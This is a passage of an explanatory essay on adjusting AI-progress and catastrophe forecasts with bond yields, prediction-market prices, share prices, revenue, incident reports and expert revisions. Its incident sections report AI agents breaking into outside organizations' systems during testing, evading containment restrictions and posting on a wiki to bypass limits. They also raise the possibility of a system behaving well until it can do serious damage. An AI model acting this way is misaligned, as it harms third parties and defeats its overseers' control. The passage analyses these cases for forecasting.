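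Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities around the release of impressive AI models, although under the standard theory they should have risen. The fall began before the release date, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models, and lasted about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the median forecast changed on Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13 others. Yields fell clearly only in the first group.

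Bond yields move constantly for other reasons, so the researchers tested whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test, they replaced the release dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same years and counted how often the random dates produced equally large changes. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table shows the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds they examined.

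| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AI date moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AI date moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and weaker for the longer one. A third test compared the size of the changes and showed the same contrast. The correlation between changes in the Metaculus date and changes in the ten-year yield was 0.50 over the shorter period, but only 0.15 and not significant over the longer one. The pattern held after removing any single release, but removing some combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

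To interpret the fall, Andrews and Farboodi calculated the change in interest rates for periods starting at least ten years ahead. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, relative to ordinary dates. In the Ramsey rule, if impatience stays the same, a fall in r must come from δ or γg. If it all came from δ, the average release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from growth, and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but its effect would have been larger at longer horizons, and they found almost no sign of that pattern.

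These changes are implausibly large when added up. Over 30 releases, they total 2.93 percentage points of yearly risk or 1.47 percentage points of growth. Since a probability can't fall below zero, under the first reading investors must have initially believed that the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance was at least 2.9%.

Andrews and Farboodi could also rule out a change in extinction risk as the only cause. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should leave their relative price the same. Around AI releases, long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones, which suggests that investors expected less inflation.

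### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that sample are closed, which means users can't download them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases (23 open and 24 closed). The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points in the 15 trading days on either side of a closed release and rose by 11 to 15 around an open one. The difference was significant (p < 0.01), although the rise for open models was only borderline significant on its own. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

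Yields are harder to use as a measure of AI progress if they react in opposite directions to open and closed models. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and the Metaculus date moved by similar amounts around both, so investors may be responding to who will profit from the technology, or to which companies will borrow money to use it. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier and those after which it moved later. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell after good news, but the fall was less significant, so the result depends partly on which releases are included.

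### Three other explanations for falling yields

Economists have proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields.

If AI makes shareholders rich but reduces the value of other people's work, those people may save more and buy safe bonds. In a model of this by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. But in an earlier model by Maresca (2025), expectations of transformative AI could push interest rates up well before the technology arrives. Reasonable assumptions can therefore lead to either higher or lower rates. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the inequality argument and thought it overrated, because wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices and growth of 30% would have to benefit almost everyone.

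Demand for safe assets might also rise because the people who gain most from AI save more. In Ricardo Caballero's model, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, AI raises the wealth of people who already save a large share of it. They put some of the extra savings into bonds, which lowers yields. In this case, yields can fall even while everyone's consumption is growing.

Finally, government debt might become safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig pointed out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere in the essay they give 101. The earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study found that yields fell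 by 9 basis points over 15 days. On this view, that would mean the average release raised expected growth by about 0.01 percentage points, whereas under the Ramsey rule, a similar fall implies lower growth.

| Explanation | What a fall in yields implies about growth | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule | Slower growth, or a lower chance of extinction or abundance | Yields fell most after good news about AI; the implied changes are very large |
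| Unequal gains | Faster growth, mostly for shareholders | US share prices didn't rise unusually around releases |
| Demand for safe assets | Faster growth | The same |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth | The cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved, and the gap between corporate and government yields didn't widen after good news |

None of this evidence is decisive. For example, investors in private AI companies could have become much richer without any effect on stock market prices.

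### How much a fall in yields should move a forecast

A forecaster who isn't sure which way yields should move has to average over the possibilities. Take the running example, with a 70% chance of an Automated Coder before 2030, and suppose that yields fall by 10 basis points around a major release. She thinks this had a 40% chance of happening if the Automated Coder comes later or never. If it comes before 2030, she puts the chance at 60% on the theory that faster AI progress lowers yields, and at 20% on the theory that it raises them. (All these numbers are invented.)

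| Confidence that faster AI lowers yields | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 74% |
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 64% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 54% |

If she finds both theories equally plausible, the fall tells her nothing, however carefully someone measured it.

Even these ratios overstate the evidence from a single release, because yields are noisy. Suppose unrelated news moves a long-term yield with a standard deviation of 30 basis points over the whole period, and good AI news lowers it by 10 on average. A fall of exactly 10 is then only 1.06 times as likely with good AI news as without any. If there is a one-in-four chance that good news raises yields by 10 instead, the ratio drops to 1.00. Averaging over 30 releases can show that investors react to AI, but an overlay depends on what one particular release meant.

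A movement like this should therefore get a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the forecast at 70/20/10. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates would deserve more attention if inflation and monetary policy didn't explain it. It would still be evidence about economic growth or extinction, and an Automated Coder could arrive years before either. Low rates are weaker evidence that investors don't expect rapid progress, because unequal gains could keep rates low even if they did.

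### Long-dated prediction markets

Prediction markets seem to avoid these problems because people can bet on AI events directly. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people often read a price of 50 cents as a 50% chance. This works well for events a few weeks away. Björkegren mentions that the price of a Polymarket contract on GPT-5's release date began to rise four days before OpenAI released the model.

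Prices for contracts on distant events are affected by the interest traders give up while they wait. If a platform pays no interest on stakes and safe investments earn 4% a year, a dollar due in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹ = 70 cents today. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance will pay at most 0.50 × 70 = 35 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. She will also pay at most 35 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't, so she won't bet against the event unless the first contract's price is above 65 cents. If that price is between 35 and 65 cents, she does better by keeping her money in safe investments.

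In general, if d is today's value of a dollar on the payment date, a person with probability p won't trade at any price between

p × d and 1 − (1 − p) × d.

| Years until payment | Prices consistent with a true 50% | Highest price for an impossible event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.30 |

The last column matters most for catastrophe forecasts. Even if everyone agrees that an event is impossible, its nine-year contract could trade at 30 cents, because betting against it would earn less than keeping the money in a bank account. A low price is therefore very poor evidence that traders see a real risk. A nine-year contract priced at 50 cents is consistent with any probability from 29% to 71%.

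Interest on open positions narrows the range. If the platform pays 3% and other safe investments pay 4%, a true probability of 50% is consistent with prices from 0.46 to 0.54 over nine years. Before using a price, a forecaster should check whether the platform pays interest on this contract, whether the interest covers the whole stake, and whether the platform can change the rate before the contract pays out. She should record these terms with the price, since a change in interest policy can move a long-dated price even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

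Even full interest on traders' stakes doesn't correct the price when the event itself changes the value of money. If traders expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them in a world with early transformative AI, then a 50% chance of that world gives a price of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50) = 33 cents. A contract on human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

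### Thin trading and resolution wording

Many long-dated contracts have few traders. Suppose the best offer to buy is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 52. A site that displays the midpoint will show 46%, and one that displays the last trade might show either 40% or 52%, depending on whether the last person sold or bought. If someone places a $200 order that clears out the cheapest offers, the displayed probability can jump by ten points without any news. A forecaster can guard against this by recording both offers and the amount of money available at each, and using an average over several days. If a small order could have caused the whole movement, it isn't a good reason to change the forecast.

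Metaculus and Manifold don't have this problem in the same form, because users don't stake ordinary money. But as Chow and colleagues note, this also removes the main argument for trusting a market, which is that people can profit by correcting its mistakes.

The wording of a contract can matter as much as its price. The Metaculus question in the bond study, for instance, requires a single AI system to pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on several knowledge tests. An Automated Coder needs no robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the Metaculus date while coding kept improving rapidly.

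Andrews and Farboodi found a case where two forecasting questions moved in opposite directions. Around the 13 releases that moved the general-AI date later, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose three times and fell once, with an average increase of half a percentage point. Judged by that probability, the disappointing releases were mildly good news, which may be why yields didn't rise after them.

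A forecaster can use Jeffrey's rule to update on a contract whose wording differs from her milestone. Suppose a contract asks whether any leading AI company will announce before 2030 that it has achieved general AI, and she judges from the price that traders put the chance at 60%. She thinks an Automated Coder will arrive before 2030 in 85% of the futures with such an announcement and in 45% of the others. Her probability of an Automated Coder before 2030 is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 45% = 69%. If the traders' probability rises ten points to 70%, hers rises four points to 73%. The conversion would be wrong if the price rose because a company hinted that it would announce general AI for marketing reasons, since the 85% would then be too high.

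### What share prices measure

Shares are easier to trade than long-dated contracts, but their link to AI capability is less direct. A share's value depends on the company's future profits and on the interest rate investors use to convert those profits into today's money. For the stock market as a whole, if dividends grow at the same rate as the economy,

price / yearly dividends = 1 / (r − g).

Faster growth raises g, but according to the Ramsey rule it also raises r. Combining the two formulas, and leaving out catastrophe, gives 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g). The result depends on γ, as this example with ρ at 3% shows:

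| γ | Price relative to dividends, growth of 2% | Growth of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 |

Economists don't agree on the value of γ, so they can't say whether an AI boom should make the average share more or less expensive relative to its dividends. Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever γ is, so investors who fear AI may offset the effect of those who expect it to make them rich. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to use interest rates, which both groups push up in their theory.

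Share prices showed no clear reaction to AI releases in the event studies. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved around releases much as they did on random dates. Björkegren saw hints that US technology shares did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

A single company's share price also depends on competition. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, and commentators blamed the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model a week earlier. Investors apparently feared that companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. A forecaster who treated Nvidia's share price as a measure of AI progress would have updated in the wrong direction, because R1 was an advance in AI capability.

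Comparing several companies can help show whether a rise in one company's share price reflects faster AI progress, profits expected to come from rivals, or a change in interest rates. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion gains 20% after a release, while rivals worth $1 trillion in total lose 10%. Both changes equal $100 billion, so investors have moved expected profits from the rivals to the company without changing their view of the industry. If the rivals had also gained, the release would be better evidence of faster progress, though a forecaster would still have to subtract the movement of the whole market to remove the effect of changes in interest rates.

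Share prices can also affect AI progress directly. High prices let companies raise money more cheaply and buy more computing power. In Caballero's model, wealth from an AI boom lowers interest rates, which supports further investment in AI. A forecaster who thinks this is happening should revise her projection of compute rather than treat the share price as a hint about capability.

### What company revenue measures

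Revenue has an advantage over share prices because it records what customers have already paid and doesn't depend on interest rates or distant profits. It was also one of the few practical signals among the top questions in the conditional-trees study. But it reflects both how useful AI is and how much companies can charge for it. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models priced 70% to 90% below closed models of equal capability. If all of a company's customers switched to such a model and used it just as much, the revenue from serving them would fall by 70% to 90%, even though AI's capabilities hadn't changed.

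Revenue growth needs the same kind of breakdown. An AI company's revenue might triple in a year. If customers who left competitors account for a factor of 1.5 and wider use of existing products for a factor of 1.25, the remaining factor is 3/(1.5 × 1.25) = 1.6. Only that part could reflect new capabilities, and some of it may come from higher prices. Using total industry revenue removes the first factor, because customers who switch between companies cancel out. The second is harder to remove, since businesses can take years to adopt a technology and revenue may keep rising long after capability has stalled.

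A forecaster should also check whether her base forecast already includes revenue. The AI Futures Model uses revenue as an anchor, so only the difference between actual revenue and the model's figure would be new information.

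## Using news and incident reports

Prices and revenue are already numbers, but a forecaster has to turn news reports into a count of dated events before she can use them. She can't just count the reports, because one event can produce a single report or hundreds. Reports can also appear the next day or eight months later, so she has to estimate how many events she hasn't heard about yet.

### From reports to events

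She should decide what counts as an event before she reads the reports. For a forecast of catastrophe from AI systems that escape human control, she might count each time an AI agent enters an outside organization's computers without authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to a customer of another technology company, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). When OpenAI later decided whom to notify, it used a broader definition that included any outside website its models might have affected. It had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. If she switched from the first definition to the second partway through a chart, the chart would show an enormous rise, at least partly because of the switch.

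Next, she groups reports of the same event. On July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began an evaluation in which models went beyond what they were authorized to do. AISI and OpenAI (2026) described it on August 4, and Anthropic mentioned it on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI identified 19 separate events within the evaluation, two of them involving an OpenAI model. A careless reader could count this as one, three or 19 incidents.

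Each event needs two dates. The forecaster uses the date it happened to assign it to a period when calculating a rate, and the date it was disclosed to check whether the base forecast could have included it. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic made public on September 9. It belongs in January's count, but it was new information for anyone using a base forecast from mid-August.

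The forecaster also has to check whether the base forecast already included the event. If it included about two such incidents a quarter, seeing two in a quarter is no reason to raise the estimate of risk. For the 70/20/10 forecast, most incident reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because agents can enter a poorly protected system whether the Automated Coder is two years away or ten.

### Correcting for late reports

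Recent months nearly always look quieter than they were, because some of their events haven't become public yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem, since doctors and laboratories take time to report cases. They arrange the reports in a table, with a row for each period in which cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) calls this a "reporting triangle", because the cells for recent cases with long delays are still empty.

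Here is an invented table for AI incidents as it might look on May 1, assuming that every incident becomes public within two months of the month in which it happens:

| Month of incident | Disclosed the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| February | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| March | 4 | 4 | | 8 |
| April | 4 | | | 4 |

Incidents seem to have fallen from 12 in February to 4 in April. But January and February are complete, and only 8 of their 20 incidents (40%) became public in the same month. By the end of the following month, 14 of 20 (70%) had. The correction is

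estimated total = reports so far / share normally disclosed by now.

April's 4 reports therefore suggest 4/0.4 = 10 incidents, and March's 8 suggest 8/0.7 = 11. The apparent fall has almost disappeared.

The estimate for April has a wide range. If each incident independently has a 40% chance of early disclosure, a standard calculation gives a 95% range from 4 to 19. The 40% share is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 incidents. A true share of 25% would give an estimate of 16, and a share of 60% would give about 7.

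Including the incomplete rows makes the share too high. In the whole table, 16 of 32 reports came in the same month, which gives a share of 50% and lowers April's estimate to 8. This error is called *right truncation*. Recent incidents with long delays are missing, so the delays look shorter than they are. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring right truncation causes the average delay to be underestimated.

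Reporting delays can also change. The mpox researchers fitted their model only to recent data so that it would reflect how quickly clinics were reporting at the time, rather than earlier in the outbreak. An AI forecaster has far fewer events to work with, so discarding old ones may leave almost no data.

The method also fails when there are no reports, because zero divided by any share is still zero. A forecaster can calculate an upper limit instead. If incidents happen at random, then seeing no reports is consistent, at the 95% level, with an expected number of incidents up to

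3 / share normally disclosed by now.

The limit is 7.5 if 40% of incidents become public and 60 if 5% do, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence when that share is small.

### The 2026 disclosures of unauthorized access

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organizations' systems without authorization during research or testing. The table combines the companies' posts with reports from Reuters and Tom's Guide. The company Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers.

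| Company and test | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Outside organizations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test | July 11–13 | July 21 | 2 |
| Anthropic, three incidents with Irregular | From April | July 30 | 3 |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not stated | August 4 | 1 |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not stated | August 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident with Irregular | January | September 9 | 1 |
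| Google, with Irregular | May | July to September | 3 |

The total is 11 organizations or eight incidents, but the incidents come from only two sources, OpenAI's own testing and Irregular's. When Meta disclosed its case, Irregular said the problem was exactly the same one Anthropic had already reported (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Some of the organizations may even be the same, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a test whose invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and neither names the victim.

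The disclosure dates cluster because one disclosure prompted others. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company responded by starting a review of its own tests on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI of its case on July 29, and OpenAI and Meta made their disclosures the following week. A chart of these companies' incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden wave starting on July 21, even though the earliest incident happened in January.

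The delays therefore depended mostly on when someone looked. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Gregory Allen, a former US defense official, said that Anthropic found the incidents because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common they are (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

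Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that the review had missed a set of tests with internet access, including the January incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others. This result is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but it is not evidence about companies that haven't searched theirs.

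Outside researchers found another case, in which OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a little-used German wiki in June. A group led by the Nightingale Collective described the posts on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it promptly, but put the wiki episode in a different category. Days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers had found more sites that the agents had reached.

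For a reporting triangle, a forecaster should keep incidents found in these reviews separate from those that became public in the ordinary way. The incidents found in reviews show how much had been missing, but the others are a better guide to how quickly the next incident will become public. The Hugging Face attack took ten days from its start to OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI's evaluation also took ten. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a research company's agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI on October 20, and the incident was public by November 16. Right truncation also biases these examples toward short delays, because any recent incident with a delay of eight months is still unknown.

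### What incident databases miss

Several organizations collect incidents, so forecasters don't have to search the news themselves. The best known collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. The pass rates multiply, so if 80% of incidents pass each stage, only 26% reach the database. If detection alone improves from 40% to 80%, the number of recorded incidents doubles even if the number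 of actual incidents stays the same.

Incident databases miss some kinds of incidents more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyzed 1,901 incidents, explains that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found a similar bias toward English-language sources. It also suggests that databases undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is no single event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that a report can take months to enter a database, and that technical incidents in which nobody dies attract little news coverage. Unauthorized access during testing is an incident of this kind.

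Changes in coverage are a bigger problem for an overlay than a constant gap in coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), more public attention to AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes individual incidents less newsworthy. The paper suggests that growing underreporting probably has the larger effect overall. It also notes that companies' own figures depend on how much they invest in detection. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

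Dates also need checking. The OECD monitor's September 1 entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary and covers three breaches that happened between April and July and became public on July 30. Someone who counted entries by month would record them as one incident in September.

### Updating a rate when reporting has changed

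Once she has a count, the forecaster can combine it with what she believed before. Suppose she expected one reported incident a quarter, and trusted that figure as much as she would trust four quarters of data. Her prior is then worth 4 incidents in 4 quarters. If 6 reports arrive in the next quarter, the new rate is

(prior incidents + new reports) / (prior quarters + new quarters × change in reporting).

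This is Bayes' rule for events that happen independently at a steady rate. The last term adjusts for changes in reporting. If companies now disclose twice the share of incidents they used to, one quarter's reports provide as much evidence as two quarters' reports did before.

| Assumption | Calculation | Incidents a quarter, at the old level of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting is unchanged | (4 + 6) / (4 + 1) | 2.0 |
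| Reporting has doubled | (4 + 6) / (4 + 2) | 1.67 |
| Reporting is unchanged, but all 6 reports have one cause | (4 + 1) / (4 + 1) | 1.0 |

The 95% range is about 1.0 to 3.4 for the first row and about 0.8 to 2.9 for the second, so the correction for reporting is small compared with the uncertainty. Grouping matters more, because the six reports are not independent events if they came from one fault in one testing company's setup, as most of the 2026 cases may have.

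The number of reports is also evidence about whether reporting has doubled. Under the forecaster's prior, six reports in a quarter are about ten times as likely if reporting has doubled as if it hasn't. If she started with even odds that it had doubled, she should now be 91% confident that it has, and her average estimate of the rate is 1.70.

She also has direct evidence that reporting changed in 2026. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of behavior it had observed over the previous six months. Counting those by date of disclosure would give six incidents in one day. In aviation, too, voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents, according to research on US airlines cited in the FlightFinder paper. A serious incident can therefore raise the number of reports for some time even if the underlying rate of incidents stays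 the same.

The same arithmetic applies when the use of AI grows, but the result means something different. If companies ran twice as many agents in the latest quarter and reporting stayed the same, then 1.67 is the quarterly rate for the old number of agents. The expected total is now 3.3 a quarter because the additional agents cause additional incidents, whereas more reporting only reveals incidents that would have happened anyway.

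The right measure of use for calculating an incident rate is often hard to find. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 runs, but it may have done so in only a small fraction of them. The share that led to a break-in could be much higher among runs in which a model ended up connected to real systems.

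### From small incidents to catastrophe

A catastrophe forecast can use an incident rate only through an assumption about how incidents become disasters. In the simplest version,

expected catastrophes = number of incidents × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe.

If the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe stays the same, twice as many incidents means twice the risk from this source. But nobody has measured that chance, and a short record of incidents without a catastrophe can't show that it is small. After ten such incidents, it could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 incidents without a catastrophe.

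The risk of catastrophe can fall while the number of incidents rises, because companies fix faults after an incident and newer models may behave better. Of the three models in Anthropic's first disclosure, only the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. A catastrophe may also happen without smaller incidents first, for instance if a capable system behaves well until it gets an opportunity to do serious damage.

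The cause of an incident may therefore be more informative than the number of incidents. Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their cases to tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, and the company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions meant to contain them, and OpenAI attributed this to misaligned behavior. For someone worried about AI systems that resist control, this case deserves a higher likelihood ratio than another misconfigured test. How long the other incidents went unnoticed is also evidence, because a forecast of catastrophe depends partly on whether people would detect a problem early enough to respond.

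These judgments lead to modest updates. To use invented numbers, if a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thinks the year's incidents are 1.3 times as probable in futures that end in catastrophe as in futures that don't, her new estimate is 6.4%. If an incident also leads a company to pause training, it affects the forecast separately, by changing the speed of development that the forecast assumes.

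### Language models as readers of news

Nobody can read every report about AI, so a forecaster might have a language model read them and adjust the forecast. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) tested how language models update forecasts in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using a benchmark called EvolveCast. They matched 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news articles that appeared around the time users posted comments, which gave 1,613 pairs. Each model made one forecast without the article and one with it. They then compared the change with how the Metaculus community's forecast changed over the same period.

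When the models stated their confidence as a number, their updates went in the same direction as the community's (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three options. On average, the models' forecasts were further from the community's after reading the news than before. Giving the models all the articles since the question opened, instead of only the latest, made the two larger reasoning models worse.

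The models did better when asked only for the direction of the change, and the best one matched the community in nearly 49% of cases. This suggests that they could extract some of the meaning from an article but had trouble turning it into a probability. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were inconsistent and often too small. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) objects that their main results don't directly compare the sizes of the models' and humans' updates, so the evidence that the models' updates were inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they were too small.

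The models in EvolveCast were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to today's leading systems. Newer work is more encouraging about models that search for information themselves. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two versions of a forecasting agent on 408 questions from three benchmarks. Their forecasts generally became more accurate between the start and end of their research, although one version improved little in the final quarter. In one case, the agent found a market price for the question and used it in its forecast, so a forecaster who also added that price to her overlay would count it twice.

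More news doesn't reliably improve forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent articles improved some forecasts but worsened others, where models gave too much weight to rumors or the latest events, or strayed from the question's exact definition. *The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Ten articles based on one company's announcement are one piece of evidence, and a model that counts them as ten will change its forecast too much.

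A language model can update a forecast by estimating likelihoods for use in Bayes' rule or by revising the probability directly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found direct revision more accurate. Its system keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and the model revises both after each search. But when a model revises a probability directly, nobody can check how much weight it gave to each report, which makes the result harder to use as an overlay.

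For now, language models are better suited to preparing the evidence than to deciding how far it should move the forecast. A model can extract the two dates from each report, suggest which reports describe the same event, and quote the supporting passages so that a person can check them. The forecaster then chooses the likelihood ratio herself.

If she does want a model to propose updates, she can test it first. She can give it the same report in several wordings and distrust its updates if they vary widely. She can also check that its updates average out to zero whatever its starting probability, as a consistent forecaster's should. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this test to detect whether language models' updates favor their initial estimates. If a model's estimates rise on average after it reads the news when they start above 50%, and fall when they start below 50%, the updates partly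 reflect where it started and she shouldn't add them to the forecast.

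## Using expert and crowd revisions without counting evidence twice

When an expert changes her forecast, she has usually read the same benchmark results, market prices and news reports as everyone else. Her revision adds new evidence only to the extent that it reflects something she knows or has worked out that is not already in the base forecast or the overlay's signals.

### One survey, counted twice

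The invented survey of engineers moved the running example from 70/20/10 to 77/18/5. Suppose an expert who also held 70/20/10 reads the survey, does the same arithmetic and announces 77/18/5. If the forecaster treats the announcement as another signal of the same strength, she multiplies by the survey's likelihoods a second time:

| When the Automated Coder arrives | Base | After the survey | After counting it again through the expert |
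|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| From January 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Nothing happened between the last two columns except that a second person read the survey. With five such experts, the forecast would reach 93/7/0.

To avoid this, the forecaster can work with odds, p/(1 − p), and divide out what she has already counted. The survey multiplied her odds of an Automated Coder before 2030 by 1.43. Suppose another expert has read the survey, talked to engineers at two other companies, and gone from 50% to 70%. The expert's odds have risen from 1 to 2.33. Dividing 2.33 by 1.43 leaves 1.63 for what the expert learned elsewhere, which takes the forecaster from 77% to 84%. Multiplying by the full 2.33 would have taken her to 89%.

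The division assumes that the expert gave the survey as much weight as the forecaster did. If she found it more convincing, part of the 1.63 reflects her different reading of the same survey rather than new evidence, so it's worth asking her what she would forecast without it.

Experts also revise their forecasts to correct mistakes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to model the time a company needs to retrain its AI before a software improvement takes effect, which slowed the later stages of its forecast. Other forecasters have good reason to make the same revision only if their base forecast leaves out retraining.

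Sometimes one expert's forecast already includes another's opinion. Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift partly reflects the views of Eli Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who said that automated AI research was coming soon. Adding those researchers' own forecasts to the group's would count their views again.

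### Averaging in log-odds

A forecaster can average several expert estimates directly, but when the probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. She can avoid this by averaging in *log-odds*, which means converting each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), averaging the results and converting back to a probability. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the plain average is 5.05% and the log-odds average is 1.04%.

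This would have made a large difference in the follow-up to the conditional-trees study, where two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates and the average rose almost as much. If the other five had kept their estimates unchanged, the log-odds average would have risen by a factor of only 4^(2/7), or about 1.5.

Averaging log-odds has the opposite weakness, because very low estimates can dominate the result. An estimate of zero has log-odds of negative infinity, so it makes the whole average zero, and an estimate of 0.0001% can still pull the average down sharply. The forecaster can limit this effect by setting a floor, such as 0.01%, before she looks at the answers.

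Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose two experts both start at 70%, and each sees evidence that doubles their odds, raising their forecast to 82%. The average is then 82%, which is right if they saw the same evidence. If they saw different evidence, the odds should double twice, giving 90%.

### The effective number of sources

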